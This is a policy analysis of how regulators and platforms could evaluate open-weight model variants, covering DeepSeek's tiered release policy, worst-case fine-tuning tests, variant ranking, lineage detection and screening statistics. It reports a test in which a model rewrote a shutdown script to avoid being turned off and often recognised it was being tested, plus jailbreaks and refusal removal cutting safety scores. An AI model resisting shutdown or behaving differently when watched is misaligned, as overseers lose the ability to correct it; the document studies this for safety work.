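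In each domain, DeepSeek compares the candidate with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that overall ability does not affect the classification. A model that trails the leaders on average could still be the most dangerous in one domain.

| Level in a domain | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
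|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to a red line, meaning a level of danger that DeepSeek won't accept; safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; consideration of a phased release; approval by the company's ethics committee |
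| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The same analysis, showing a documented safety margin below the red line; committee approval |

刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek will test every open-weight candidate in all four domains without the filters used in its online service. Those filters run on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download the weights don't get them.

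The policy is much more specific about open weights than the American frameworks are, but outsiders will find it hard to check. As ChinaTechNews notes, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full margin analyses for the strongest models. Nobody outside the company can tell how close two scores must be for one model to "match" another. The ethics committee has at least seven members, including product and operations staff, who have an interest in releasing models. However, DeepSeek says it will keep its evaluation and release teams independent of each other.

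Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives an idea of how the levels would work. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but had no say in the tests or findings. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The model would probably be L1 in every domain, because its dangerous capabilities in each were below those of the best open and closed models.

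Yet the model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant tests without filters, and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advise interpreting these results with caution because the model often recognised that it was being tested. They also note that lower dangerous capabilities don't necessarily mean lower risk in use. DeepSeek's evaluators ask both whether a model has an ability and whether it is inclined to use it. But if the level depends mainly on capability, a model with worrying propensities could still receive the lightest treatment.

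Testing without filters is also not a worst-case test, because the model's trained refusals remain in place. When Concordia used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who retrains the weights could remove the refusals altogether.

DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and repost them without telling the company. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the company follows public reports and research about its models after release. This may reveal a dangerous variant, but only once it is in circulation. To assess other people's variants before they circulate, a developer has to test what others could make from its weights.

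### Testing a worst case before release

Before publishing a model's weights, its developer can modify the model as a well-resourced attacker would, by removing its refusals, training it in dangerous skills and giving it tools, and then test the result. If this version is still acceptably safe, evaluators can skip testing those skills in variants made with the same resources or fewer.

OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion weights, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. For biology, they then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable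 system and find hidden text.

The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the retrained model without any special training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

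METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They saw a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and questioned OpenAI's staff for an hour. According to the gpt-oss model card, the three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It added training data and a test on fixing faulty laboratory procedures, and tried stronger agent software. These changes improved the experiment, but the reviewers did not repeat it themselves.

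A test like this measures the most dangerous version of the model that the testers managed to make. Someone else may make a more dangerous one with methods the testers didn't try, so the result is a lower bound on the true worst case. It is still a reasonable ceiling on the danger of other people's variants as long as the testers have better data, methods and equipment than realistic attackers.

Several developments could break that ceiling:

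- **More compute.** Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an illustrative $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, almost a quarter of the original training. A modifier could do all that and still stay below the EU's one-third rule. More inference compute can also raise the ceiling, since it allows more attempts at each task.
- **New data.** A modifier can train on worked solutions from newer models, which didn't exist when the developer ran its test. A specialist may also have laboratory records that the developer never saw.
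- **Better tools.** Agent software written for later models can help an older one search, run code and correct its mistakes.
- **New techniques.** A better training method can bring out abilities that earlier methods missed, and people can apply it to weights that have been public for years.

The ceiling for gpt-oss therefore dates from August 2025. If a developer recorded the budget, data, tools and methods behind such a result, evaluators could tell when realistic attackers had better resources or methods than the test used. The Code's last ground for reopening an assessment, which is doubt about the original tests or a material improvement in test methods, could then apply even if the model hasn't changed.

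If a repeated test finds a higher ceiling for an open-weight model, hosting platforms learn that the old evaluation no longer covers that model's variants. The developer can also consider the result before publishing its next model.

The Code's safety margin addresses the same uncertainty. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must allow for later gains in capability, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and people getting around the safeguards. It should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. For open weights, the margin has to last as long as people keep using the model, because nobody can add safeguards to the copies later.

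### When the baseline rises

Every comparison permits some increase, if only because tests can't detect very small ones, and these increases can add up. Suppose a platform accepts any fine-tune that complies with dangerous requests at a rate no more than 2 percentage points above its parent's. Ten successive fine-tunes could raise the compliance rate from 5% to 25%. If accuracy on hazardous questions stays at 70%, effective dangerous capability rises fivefold on Dombrowski and colleagues' measure, from 0.035 to 0.175, even though every fine-tune passed.

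If each step has an allowance of d, comparing each version with its parent permits a total increase of n × d after n steps, while comparing every version with the original permits only d. In the example, the second fine-tune would already fail the comparison with the original, because it reaches 9% and the limit is 7%.

Appendix 2 of the Code appears to require this kind of fixed reference. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full process, and a model that a company accepted by comparison has skipped parts of it. On this reading, a company that accepted model B only because it resembled model A can't use B as the reference for model C. This restriction isn't explicit in the Code, and the AI Office should make it so. Anthropic's 2024 framework instead dealt with gradual change by requiring a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning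 and similar methods had accumulated.

A fixed reference doesn't help if the rule compares each model with the best one available, because the best model changes with new releases. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability and the best closed model scores 70. Under DeepSeek's policy, a model that scores 69 is L2 and needs a red-line analysis and committee approval. Several developers, each following the same policy, then publish models that score 52, 54, 56 and so on up to 70. A new model that scores 69 is now L1 and goes through the standard procedure, although it is just as dangerous as the earlier model with the same score.

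DeepSeek's red lines could serve as a fixed limit, but the red-line analysis applies only to L2 and L3 models. L1 models are covered only by the general rule that DeepSeek won't release a model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. 程 reports that DeepSeek's evaluators must also record both the risk a model adds and its contribution to the cumulative risk. The cumulative risk is the right figure to watch here, but watching it won't stop gradual growth unless DeepSeek sets a limit on it.

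EU rules have moving baselines too. A company doesn't have to follow the Code's security measures for a model less capable than one anyone can download, so each stronger open release exempts more closed models from them. The AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They urged the Commission to keep the focus on the frontier as hundreds of models pass the Act's compute threshold. A model at the frontier today could then fall outside the rules in a few years without becoming any safer.

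OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

One argument for a moving baseline is that withholding a model achieves little when anyone can download a stronger one. This is sound where the stronger model is a real substitute, but often it isn't. If the strongest open model needs a rack of expensive chips and a new variant with the same score runs on a laptop, many more people can misuse the variant. A second argument is that, in some fields, the same ability may become less dangerous with time. Once defenders have used AI to find and fix the flaws in their software, a model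 that can find only those flaws is less of a threat. This argument is weaker for biology, where defences such as vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches.

Regulators can keep the benefits of comparison if they also set fixed limits. The Code requires companies to define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A tier defined as "gives a novice substantial help with a known biological weapon" stays the same when a competitor releases a stronger model. A hosting platform could use comparison to decide how much testing a variant needs and a fixed tier to decide whether to keep hosting it.

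Someone also has to evaluate the baseline. A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could fully evaluate the strongest open-weight model in each domain every six months and publish how close it comes to the fixed tiers. Platforms and smaller developers could then use that model as their baseline without each paying to evaluate it. If the baseline had already crossed a tier, they would know that a variant could be too dangerous to host even if no more dangerous than what is already available.

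## Signals for finding and ranking new variants

Someone has to pick a variant out of millions before anyone can compare it with a reference model. A platform can do much of this sorting without running the model, using the variant's page, its file, its download record and what people write about it. Some of this evidence bears on how much harm the variant could do, some on how far it has spread, and some on whether people intend to misuse it.

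### How many variants there are, and who makes them

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to build family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members in five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct descendants, of which 13 were quantized copies and 5 were fine-tunes. The other 128 models all descended from two of those fine-tunes, so anyone who watched only IBM's model and its direct descendants would have missed them.

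Many makers of model variants are hard for a regulator to reach. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads until late 2022. Among models published in the last year of the data, unaffiliated individuals accounted for 34% of downloads and international or online organisations for another 24%. Publishers that quantize, fine-tune or repackage other people's models have also become much more popular.

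According to theCUBE Research, the number of public models on Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, or about 2,500 a day. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing daily.

Most of these models have few users. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's report, says that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of models, about 44,000, account for 99.2% of all downloads. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues counted 851,000 models with more than 200 downloads, twice as many as the later figures imply. The two counts probably define a download differently, but both show that downloads are heavily concentrated. A platform could cover nearly all recorded downloads by watching a small fraction of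 its models, but it would miss dangerous new variants at first because every new variant starts with few downloads.

Models without refusals are a small but fast-growing share of all models. In May 2026, the US public broadcaster NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models labelled as having had their refusals removed by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the whole platform only about doubled in 2025. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched more widely and found 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026: 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, when making them became largely automatic, and about 338 a month after that. These totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the repositories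 and nobody checked a sample by hand.

### What the page and the file reveal

An uploader can name a variant's parent and tag the variant as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized copy. These two facts are the best guide to potential harm that a platform can get without extra work, because if it knows what the parent can do without safeguards, it can often set an upper limit on the harm the variant could do. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the adoption of open models, uses the same tags to count derivatives.

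The parent field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that over 60% of models on the platform document no parent. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) found no recorded parent for about 60% of models that handle both images and text, although some of those may be new models rather than variants. A publisher can also hide a variant's origin by naming a harmless relative as its parent.

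Tags are more useful when they show something unusual. Cebrian found that only 50 of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-generating models (about 0.2%) became image-and-text models. Fine-tunes whose declared task differs from their parent's are therefore rare enough for someone to check each one, and they may have abilities that the parent's evaluators never tested.

A name or description that advertises missing refusals indicates potential harm and, more weakly, intent. Such labels are noisy. 10a Labs's searches returned 17,727 candidates, but 30% were irrelevant, and 21% of the original models they identified had no indication of the technique used. A publisher can avoid the search by choosing a neutral name, but then people looking for such a model will struggle to find it too. This signal therefore works best for variants whose makers want a large audience.

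The strength of the base model matters more than the label, because removing refusals from a model that knows little about weapons exposes little dangerous knowledge. The best measure of strength is a test of the base model without safeguards, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Where no such test exists, parameter count is a rough substitute that a publisher can't easily conceal. Only 23.6% of the models that Longpre and colleagues studied had a usable record of their parameter count, but estimating it from file size raised coverage to 98%. Parameter count can still mislead. The 3-billion-parameter VibeThinker, for example, competed with far larger models on reasoning tests. 10a Labs found that 41% of the repositories in its collection had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a range that runs on a laptop, so a rule that ignored small models would miss many of the models people modify.

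Training data can indicate new skills or a risk of broad misbehaviour. A model whose card lists virology papers or exploit code deserves a closer look than one whose card lists customer-service chats. Few cards are that informative. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models had a card, and that child models' cards tend to be shorter and more reliant on templates than their parents' cards. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A publisher can also describe the data truthfully but too vaguely to be useful.

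Searching model cards for worrying words is not a good way to find risky variants. Chae and colleagues counted safety keywords in the cards of the 500 most downloaded models and found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in 256 of them. Their list for that category includes "danger" and any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that only praises a model's capabilities counts as a match.

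### Signs of spread

Downloads are the most widely available measure of reach, but *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) warns that automated pipelines and repeated downloads can inflate them. For example, one popular program for running models downloads a small old model from Meta every time its developers test new code. In an extreme case reported by The AI Wire, people and programs downloaded a small model for comparing sentences 1.55 billion times in seven months, while it received 5,156 likes. Likes show attention rather than use, and only one model was in the top 25 for both likes and downloads.

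To clean the data, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, and, for many of their analyses, counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. The daily limit and the age limit suit a search for new variants well, but the 200-download minimum would remove almost every variant in its first days, when restricting it would do the most good.

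The growth rate of downloads can reveal a variant while its total is still low. A rise from 200 downloads a week to 2,000 is worth noticing, but a rise from 2 to 20 could be one person's script. Publishers can hide growth by spreading the same model over several accounts, and anyone can fake it by downloading a model repeatedly.

Copies are a larger problem for anyone counting downloads. 10a Labs found that other accounts had repackaged each original model that had its refusals removed an average of 2.4 times, usually as compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. A variant's own page can therefore show few downloads while its copies get many, so a platform should add the downloads together. Matching copies to originals is feasible because just three accounts made 52% of all 8,164 compressed copies.

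One of those three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, but 10a Labs report that downstream copies persist. They conclude that action against the few large repackagers would affect supply more than action against the many original makers. That seems right for the platform they studied. But repackaging is mostly automatic, and new accounts could take over the work, so monitoring the large repackagers is more dependable than intervening against them.

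Hugging Face is also only one source of variants. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to a model without refusals. About 43% of their instruction pages mention Ollama, a separate catalogue of models that run on a user's own computer, and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models and at about the time Ollama matured. How easily people can run a variant may therefore predict its use better than the number of uploads, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

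Download counts also leave out most use through hosting services, which run models on their own servers and sell access. 10a Labs describe a company that commissioned a model with few refusals. Others made 73 copies of that model, and 77 GitHub projects used the model or the company's service. Hosting is a strong sign of reach when a service names the exact variant, but services can rename the models they run. Public usage rankings cover only part of the market. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models, has a limited selection of models and a limited user base, and that its figures are skewed towards models unavailable through other services.

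### Signs of misuse

Applications are better evidence of intent than models are, because application makers describe what their products are for. 10a Labs's classifier labeled 25% of the 1,643 applications explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the other 75% ambiguous. A platform could therefore identify the variants that the malicious applications depend on and test those sooner. Makers can hide their intent by keeping their code private or describing it blandly.

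Reports from forums are rarer and harder to use. NPR describes a user of a cybercrime forum who asked how to get around a model's refusals and was pointed to a tool that removes them. It also describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. Both cases are evidence of intent, but NPR's account doesn't identify a variant that a platform could test in either one, and the second rests on an anonymous boast.

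An incident report that names a variant is the strongest signal, because it concerns harm that has happened or nearly happened. It is also the last signal to arrive, since investigators may find the model on a suspect's computer months later, or never. A rival or prankster can also file a false report. A credible report should move a variant to the front of the queue, but a lack of reports is only weak evidence that a variant is safe.

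### Working out an undeclared parent

If a publisher leaves the parent blank, the weights usually give it away. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and tends to move them only slightly, whereas models trained separately from random starting values end up with unrelated weights. An investigator can write the matching weights of two models as long lists of numbers, a and b, and compute their cosine similarity:

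a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity score is close to 1 for a parent model and its child, and close to 0 for unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir found a similarity of 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B and the original, and 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

Their tool, modelDNA, reads the same sampled positions in every model. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes without a specialised chip. It combines the similarity with other measures, including one that still works if someone has deliberately reordered the model's internal units. It then compares the result with a library of 37 base models and returns no firm verdict if the evidence is unclear.

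In a test on public models with documented parents, modelDNA picked the right parent for all 13 variants and made no false match in 107 wrong pairings. Because the test was small, a perfect score is still compatible with a false-match rate of up to 2.8% and a detection rate as low as 79% (at 95% confidence, if the pairings were independent).

In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) use both weights and behaviour to test whether one model descends from another. They subtract the suspected child's weights from the parent's and add the difference to the weights the parent started from, producing a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. They ask all three models the same questions, and a small trained network checks whether the child's and third model's answers together account for the parent's.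 The method found 97% of true descendants among variants of Llama-3.1-8B and 99% among variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with false-positive rates of 2% and 1%. On 20 variants from four other families, it found 98–99%, with false-positive rates of 1–3%.

Shang and colleagues included some merged models but didn't score them separately, so the method's error rate on merges is unknown. Heavier changes weaken the signal. In their tests on image classifiers, typical similarity scores fell from 0.83–0.88 for a parent to 0.54–0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39–0.45 for a great-grandparent, against at most 0.20 for unrelated models. Detection of language models dropped sharply when the researchers deleted a large share of the weights, though that also damaged the models. Distilled models were even harder to detect, and the method identified 76% of the best distilled image classifiers and 36% of the worst.

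Bin Adil and Aamir deal with merges directly. Most merging methods produce approximately a weighted average of the parents, so the sampled weights y of the merge satisfy

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1,

where each x is the sample from one candidate parent. Fitting this equation by least squares recovers the recipe. For a merge of three models with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Someone still has to supply the right candidates, and with a parent missing from the list the fitted shares describe more distant ancestry. The tool also couldn't match a model whose maker had expanded it from 32 layers to 48.

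Evidence is mixed on whether variants can still be recognised after long retraining. modelDNA recognised two variants that had gone through a lot of further training, but *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that extensive training and some kinds of pruning can change the weights too much for this family of methods to work. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested more distant relationships on over 110 pairs of models and found that earlier methods often failed to distinguish unrelated models from models of the same series but different sizes. Its own method did better by comparing how the overall size of each layer's weights, ‖W‖, rises and falls from the first layer to the last. This can at least point to a developer when the exact parent isn't public.

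A regulator that can reach a model only through an online service has to identify the model's parent from its answers. *Stemma* (2026) proposes a method for this, based on the finding that related models preserve fine patterns in the source model's responses. *AttnDiff* (2026) notes that methods based on generated text are sensitive to paraphrasing, so a service that rewrites its output could defeat them. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used refusal patterns to identify 76 derivatives with high accuracy, even after fine-tuning and merging. However, this method is vulnerable when someone breaks the model's safety training, which is when a platform would most want to know the parent.

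Error rates of 1% or 2% also add up over many comparisons. If a platform compares an unrelated model with 37 possible parents at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99³⁷, or 31%. Bin Adil and Aamir set their thresholds high because they consider a false accusation the worst mistake a lineage tool can make. A false match in ranking leads only to an unnecessary short test, so a platform could accept weaker evidence there as long as it doesn't publish the match as a finding.

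### Asking publishers to declare more

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for open-weight models that would fill many of these gaps. The card records the exact base version, the amount of further training, any merging method and any change of architecture. It also lists other models that produced training data or feedback, which matters because distillation leaves no trace in the weights. A section on behaviour covers how the model responds to direct, disguised and multi-step harmful requests, and the size of the test set. Under the template, each card covers only one release, and anyone who modifies the model must update or replace the card and repeat the safety tests after a significant change.

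They expect four objections: the cost could discourage innovation, publishers will describe their own models too favorably, nobody can enforce the rules across borders, and researchers will face new burdens. They reply that the readers are technical people who can use detailed information, and that audits, platform checks, badges and the threat of removal can support honest reporting.

The template asks for the right facts about lineage, but its eight main sections are too much to require of everyone, since most variants will never reach 200 downloads. A hobbyist will probably skip it or let an AI model fill it in. Someone with bad intentions can lie about the training data, and neither a platform nor an auditor can verify the answer from the weights.

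Publishers are also unlikely to volunteer the information to attract users. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that documentation differed between the two groups more consistently than any other kind of feature. However, Chae and colleagues found that popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in safety-related documentation among the top 500. These results are compatible because users may reward a long model card with working code examples, or popular publishers may write more, without either group caring much about the section on risks.

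A platform would do better to ask every publisher for a few facts and require the full card only when a variant looks dangerous or becomes popular. It should check the declared parent against the weights. If an answer is missing and can't be determined from the weights, the platform should assume the worst plausible one. Publishers would then have a reason to answer, since an honest description of a harmless fine-tune would move it down the queue.

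### A minimum record and a ranking rule

The record below is short enough to keep for every variant, and a platform can fill in most of it automatically.

| Entry | Who supplies it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint and upload date | Platform | Never missing for a hosted file |
| Parent or parents, with version | Publisher; platform checks the weights | Use the closest match, marked as inferred |
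| Kind of modification | Publisher | Assume weakened safeguards |
| Parent's ability without safeguards, by type of danger | Developer or public evaluator | Use the strongest evaluated model of similar size and age |
| Subject, amount and source of training data, including other models' output | Publisher | Mark as unknown |
| Downloads, with known copies and hosting services | Platform | Use the figures available and mark them as a minimum |
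| Reports of misuse | Platform, regulator or public | Mark as "none received", not "none" |

From this record, a platform can calculate a priority for testing:

priority = H × R

Potential harm, H, is K × c. K rates from 0 to 10 what the variant could do without safeguards in its most dangerous field, and c is the share of dangerous requests it will probably answer. This follows Dombrowski and colleagues' measure, except that both numbers are predicted from the record. For c, one could use 0.8 for a variant with its refusals removed, which is close to the average Sokhansanj measured, and a guess of 0.4 for an ordinary fine-tune.

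R is reach, equal to 1 + log₁₀(1 + D). D is the number of downloads of the variant and its copies in the past 30 days, or four times the past week's number if that is higher. Taking the larger figure gives weight to recent growth. The logarithm keeps unreliable download counts from dominating the result, since a tenfold error changes R by only about 1. The 1 outside the logarithm keeps a new upload from scoring zero.

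| Variant | K | c | H | D | R | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusals removed from a strong model | 9 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 5 | 36.0 |
| B: customer-service fine-tune of the same model | 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 100,000 | 6 | 21.6 |
| C: refusals removed from a weak model | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 100,000 | 6 | 9.6 |
| D: new upload, nothing declared, weights match the strong model | 9 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0 | 1 | 7.2 |

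A comes first, as it should. If the platform multiplied H by raw downloads instead, A would fall to third place, behind the customer-service model and the weak one. D comes last even though it may be as dangerous as A, so the platform should show H and R separately and test any variant above a fixed level of H, regardless of its downloads. With a level of 7, it would test both A and D immediately and rank the rest by the product.

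The formula covers help with dangerous requests but not propensities such as deception or flattery. Nothing in the record predicts those propensities well, so a platform would do better to test for them in the most widely used variants first. It should also spend a small part of its budget on variants picked at random, because testing only those the formula ranks highly would never reveal what the formula misses.

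### What no public signal shows

Someone can download a base model, modify it on their own computer and use it without publishing anything. The only public trace is a download of the base model, which looks like any other. NPR points out that these models don't need an internet connection and that their developers can't see what people ask them. A company can also fine-tune a model for internal use or serve it to customers under another name. The AI Wire repeats Hugging Face's caveat that its figures don't measure private deployments, and 10a Labs's search left out private repositories, direct downloads and Chinese platforms such as ModelScope.

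The people most able to cause serious harm have good reason to keep their variants private, so ranking public variants mainly reduces the danger from people who would use a ready-made variant but wouldn't make their own. The only evaluation that helps with private variants is a worst-case test that the developer runs before publishing the base model's weights.

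## Short screening tests and what their scores can show

Ranking by public signals might leave a platform with a few hundred variants worth testing. The platform can't fully evaluate each one, so it needs a short, mostly automated test to find those that need further testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a similar two-stage approach for the company's own models, with automated evaluations that keep up with frequent releases and periodic deeper investigations that check whether the automated results can be trusted.

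### What the battery contains

The sizes in this example are illustrative.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the score shows | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Answer questions in science, mathematics and reading that a program can mark | Whether the modification strengthened or damaged the model overall | 300 questions |
| Risk domains | Answer multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with a separate score for each | Hazardous knowledge | 200 questions per domain |
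| Refusal | Respond to openly harmful requests and to harmless ones that resemble them | Willingness to help with harm | 200 harmful and 100 harmless requests, five answers to each |
| Coherence | Nothing extra, because a program checks the answers already given | Whether the other scores mean anything | All answers |

The test includes harmless requests because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

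The battery produces about 2,400 answers, or roughly a million tokens if the model doesn't write out long reasoning. For a model with 70 billion weights, that takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Even at a twentieth of its peak speed, an H100 chip would finish in less than an hour. Testing 500 such variants would therefore take about 400 chip-hours, plus the computing needed for the AI judge that marks the answers.

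A platform should report ability and willingness separately before multiplying them, as Dombrowski and colleagues do. Suppose variant A answers 80% of the hazardous questions correctly and complies with 10% of harmful requests, while variant B answers 32% correctly and complies with 25%. The product is 0.08 for both. But B does barely better than guessing on four-option questions, whereas A has a lot of dangerous knowledge that anyone could access by removing its refusals. The platform should also record a refusal on a knowledge question as a missing answer, because marking it wrong would understate the ability of a model that often refuses.

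Compliance is also a poor measure of how harmful an answer is. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use at a family dinner. One produced a harmless remark about the economy and the other produced a list of abuse, and the judge counted both as compliance.

### Why parent and variant need identical settings

A model's score depends on how the platform runs the test. To attribute a difference in scores to the modification, the platform has to test the parent and variant with the same prompts, system instructions, answer length, temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word) and judge.

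The reasoning setting can matter more than any of these. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers, and tested whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task required. With three-quarters of the training answers harmful, the model looked almost the same as one trained only on correct advice, as long as it reasoned before answering. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the same model gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. A platform should therefore test both models with reasoning on and off, because users can often turn reasoning down to save money.

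Smaller differences in set-up can also mislead. Kaplan got scores up to about 3 points apart when he ran the same unmodified model on different server instances. In Fraser's experiments, a higher temperature raised the average rate of harmful answers from Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral models. The simplest precaution is to retest the parent model alongside each batch of variants instead of reusing an old score.

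The platform can also compare the parent model with itself. Kaplan calls this a null test, because the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points on the questions about self-interest. In 2 of the 40, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero, the number expected by chance.

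Identical settings make the comparison fair, but people may use different ones. If a variant's maker recommends a different system prompt or temperature, the platform should also run the refusal test with those settings.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the parent complies with 10 of 200 harmful requests (5%) and the variant with 24 (12%). The difference is 7 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of prompts given to each model, the standard error of the difference is

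√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/200) ≈ 0.028.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about 1.6 to 12.4 points. The variant probably does comply more often, but the increase could be trivial or could more than triple the parent's rate. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts:

| Prompts per model | 95% interval for a 7-point difference |
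|---|---|
| 50 | −3.8 to 17.8 |
| 200 | 1.6 to 12.4 |
| 800 | 4.3 to 9.7 |
| 3,200 | 5.6 to 8.4 |

This formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Since both models get the same prompts, the platform can compare them prompt by prompt and ignore the prompts on which they agree. Suppose the variant complied with 8 of the 10 prompts that the parent complied with, and with 16 others. The models then disagree on 18 prompts, the 16 that only the variant complied with and the 2 that only the parent did, and the interval shrinks to about 3.0 to 11.0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that this gain in precision requires no extra questions.

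Averaging repeated answers also helps a test detect smaller differences. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how large the difference between two typical models must be to count as significant on a test of 164 programming questions. It was 11 points with separate comparison, 8 with paired comparison, and 2 to 4 when the tester also averaged several answers to each question. The example battery therefore collects five answers to each request.

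Rewording a request adds much less information than writing an independent one. In Kaplan's data, answers to six paraphrases of one question were so similar that the variance of a comparison was up to three times what it would have been with independent questions. At three times the variance, 200 prompts paraphrased from a few dozen requests provide about as much information as 67 independent prompts.

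#### Setting a margin for "no worse than the parent"

If a platform cleared any variant that isn't significantly worse than its parent, weaker tests would be easier to pass. With 50 prompts, even the variant in the example would pass, because its interval includes zero.

Drug regulators face the same problem when a new treatment only has to be about as good as an existing one. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) describes trials in which the maker has to show that the new drug isn't worse by more than a stated margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies this approach to AI methods. The tester sets the margin before seeing any data, based on the smallest difference that matters in practice. The new method passes only if the upper end of the 95% interval for how much worse it is falls below the margin. A small test produces a wide interval, so the method usually fails,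 which gives the platform a reason to collect enough data.

With a margin of 5 points, the variant in the example fails because its interval reaches 12.4. But its scores don't show that it exceeds the margin either, since the interval starts at 1.6.

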